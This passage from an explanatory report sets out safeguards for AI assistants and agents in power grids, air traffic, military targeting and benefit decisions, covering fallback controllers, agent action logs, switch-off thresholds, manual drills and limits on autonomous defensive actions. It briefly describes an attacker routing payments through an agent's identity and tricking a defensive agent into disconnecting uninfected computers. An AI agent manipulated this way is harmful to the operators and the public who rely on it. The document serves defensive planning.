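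A power grid is harder to protect than these robots. The rover can stop when it gets too close to a wall, but a grid has to keep running, and it has thousands of changing quantities instead of a handful. Engineers could use the older automatic controls as the simple controller, but they would have to work out which conditions those controls can still recover from. Even so, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends safeguards that act while the system runs, because completely verifying realistic AI systems is still not feasible.

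V can't be calculated for an assistant that writes advice, but *GURU* adapts the idea to AI agents. The agents make proposals, a rules engine accepts or rejects them, and validated conventional software is the fallback. At the transmission company, that software would be the contingency analysis its operators already use.

### Logs and the decision to switch off

CISA recommends logging an AI system's actions under an identity unique to that system. The procurement scenario shows that this is not enough, since the attacker's payments appeared under the agent's own name and looked routine. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. With these records, if the transmission company discovers an altered document, it can find every recommendation that relied on that document. The agent should have no permission to write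 to these logs, and deleting them should require a person's approval.

Good records also help the company decide when to stop using the assistant. CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems but does not give numbers. Suppose reviewers check 200 of the assistant's answers a week and normally find about four errors, a rate of 2%. The company decides to return to manual review after any week with ten or more errors. If the true error rate stayed at 2%, this would happen in fewer than one week in 100. If drift raised the rate to 6%, the company would have about a 75% chance of reaching that threshold in the first week.

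A lower threshold would detect drift sooner but cause more needless interruptions. Some errors should also count for more than others. If the assistant misses even one combination of outages that could have caused a blackout, that is reason enough for the shift supervisor to stop using it until someone has investigated.

### Practising without the assistant

CAISO's staff need about 40 hours to review one day's outages, a full shift for five people. If a company with the same workload had cut its reviewers from five to two, they could check only 40% of the requests when the assistant failed. The fallback plan should therefore specify which requests will wait. It is usually safe to postpone routine maintenance for a few days, but it may not be safe to postpone an urgent repair.

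Rehearsals can show whether the plan works. American Public Power Association (2025) reports that more than 370 organisations took part in GridEx, North America's biggest grid security exercise, in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023. After an earlier exercise, participants considered what would happen if control centres could no longer exchange data. The resulting report recommended that the industry look at ways to keep a basic grid running with minimal data and manual methods, according to the association.

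According to Graham's *GridEx VIII*, US reliability standards require some utilities to test their incident response plans at least every 15 months, and another standard allows 36 months between tests. An operator hired just after a test could work for more than a year before the next one. Operators probably need more frequent practice. If each of a company's 40 operators spends two days a year working without the assistant, the company gives up 80 working days, a little more than a third of one full-time job. A drill on a quiet day is easier than a storm, so some practice should use recorded data from bad days.

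CISA's May 2026 request to plan for isolation is part of the CI Fortify initiative, which also includes practice in replacing systems and switching to manual operation, according to the American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that operators should assume that in a conflict their suppliers and internet connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to their control networks.

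The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) recommends working out which control systems are vital to each service and where to cut their connections. The assistant would be among the first things the transmission company disconnects, since the grid can run without it. But the head of the security company Xage told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers often move in through trusted connections long before a crisis, so disconnecting does not remove an intruder already inside.

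### Losing the supplier

The company can reduce its dependence on the supplier when it negotiates the contract. CISA suggests asking where the model runs, whether it can work without a constant internet connection and how the operator can switch off the AI features. The supplier should also promise to tell customers if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice. Requiring notice before updates would give the company time to rerun its tests.

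A company that ran the AI model on its own computers would be more independent, but it would have to maintain the model itself. Choi reports in *Control Room of the Future* that a US government laboratory has developed a grid alarm tool that runs an AI model on local computers.

Some dependencies are noticed only during recovery. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* warns about recovery procedures that depend on licensing servers. A company might have a perfect backup of its software but be unable to start it because the program must first contact the supplier to confirm the licence is valid.

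The company could also keep a second model ready and use it for one day every three months. This would expose problems such as instructions that work only with the first model. A second supplier may not help during a cloud outage or after a government order, so the manual fallback should be able to run for at least 19 days, the length of the June 2026 withdrawal.

### Utilities with one IT worker

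A large transmission company can assign people to all nine steps, but many utilities cannot. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, is particularly worried about small rural utilities that supply military bases and have "one person working on IT" (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). That person cannot both review an agent's logs every day and keep attackers out of the network.

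Such a utility can decline AI features it does not need, turn off those that arrive in new equipment, and refuse any product that requires a permanent connection to its controllers. These may be the most useful steps for it, because they take little staff time and remove some risks completely.

*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) recommends more mutual assistance, such as lending staff in an emergency and vetting products together. Microsoft paid for the workshop that led to the report, but the proposal does not depend on buying Microsoft's products. If ten utilities shared one specialist, each would get about 22 working days a year. But utilities that vet products together may all buy the same one and share its faults.

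Shared exercises are a safer way to save money. SecurityWeek (2025) reports that participation by small and medium-sized organisations rose 70% in the 2025 GridEx, and Graham describes ready-made exercises that utilities can run themselves.

### Using fast AI for defence

Security teams may object that a design that requires many human approvals is too slow. The intrusion in Booz Allen's laboratory took 16 minutes, and a team that has to wake a manager may need longer than that. Thapa and colleagues therefore list detection at machine speed among the priorities for defenders.

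Operators can limit the damage by deciding beforehand which defensive actions an AI may take alone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying agents' actions by their likely impact and by how easily people can reverse them. A defensive agent could block a suspicious account or disconnect an office laptop without waiting for approval. If it wrongly disconnects ten laptops for 15 minutes each day, the company loses two and a half hours of work a day. Disconnecting a gateway to the control equipment should need a person's approval, because a mistake could leave operators unable to see what the grid is doing.

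An attacker might also trick the defensive agent into disconnecting hundreds of uninfected computers by making them look infected. The company can reduce the damage by limiting how many computers the agent can disconnect an hour. This would slow its response to a real attack on many machines, so staff would need to be able to raise the limit quickly.

### Air traffic, targeting and benefits

Neither guidance document gives specific designs for air traffic planning, military targeting or benefit decisions. The same principles apply, but the most important safeguard differs because the harm arises differently in each.

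The main danger with an air traffic planning tool like SMART is that the whole country starts to rely on forecasts that nobody has tested in bad conditions. The Australian Signals Directorate's advice to extend an agent's access in stages suits SMART well, even though it is not an agent. The FAA could set conditions for each stage in advance, including a season of summer storms, a winter and a planned day without the tool.

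The Washington trial was too small to support a national rollout by itself. Even if all 180 reroutes in the trial were sound, the statistical rule used for the robot implies that up to about 1.7% of the tool's reroutes overall could be bad. If the tool suggested 1,000 reroutes a day, that could mean 17 bad ones. Controllers would probably catch most of them, but this would add to their work.

A staged rollout limits the damage less in military targeting, because a single mistake can kill many people and nobody can undo it. The most valuable safeguard is rechecking the data before anyone approves a strike, with software that blocks approval for any site that has changed since an analyst last confirmed its use.

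Such a check need not take as long as a full review of every target. At two hours per target, analysts would need 2,000 hours to examine 1,000 targets, but if the software held back 100, they could examine those in 200 hours. The other 900 would still need the normal review, because a building's use can change without any visible sign. A held target should stay off the list until someone resolves the doubt, even when commanders want to start quickly. Armed forces may resist this rule because it would slow some attacks on real military sites.

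An agency can usually correct a mistake about benefits if it learns of it in time. It should therefore tell people what it plans to do, explain why in words they can check, and keep paying while they reply. Suppose an agency suspects 1,000 families of wrongly claiming £100 a month and is wrong about 94% of them, as in the resolved British child benefit cases. If it stops payments during a two-month review, 940 entitled families go without a total of £188,000. If it keeps paying, the other 60 families receive a total of £12,000 they were not entitled to, some of which the agency may never recover.

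The balance is different for organised fraud, where criminals may take large sums and disappear within days. An agency could stop those payments at once but have a person review each case within a day or two. The agency also needs a system-wide threshold for suspending a rule or model, such as a set number of successful appeals on the same ground, and should then recheck every decision that rule or model affected.
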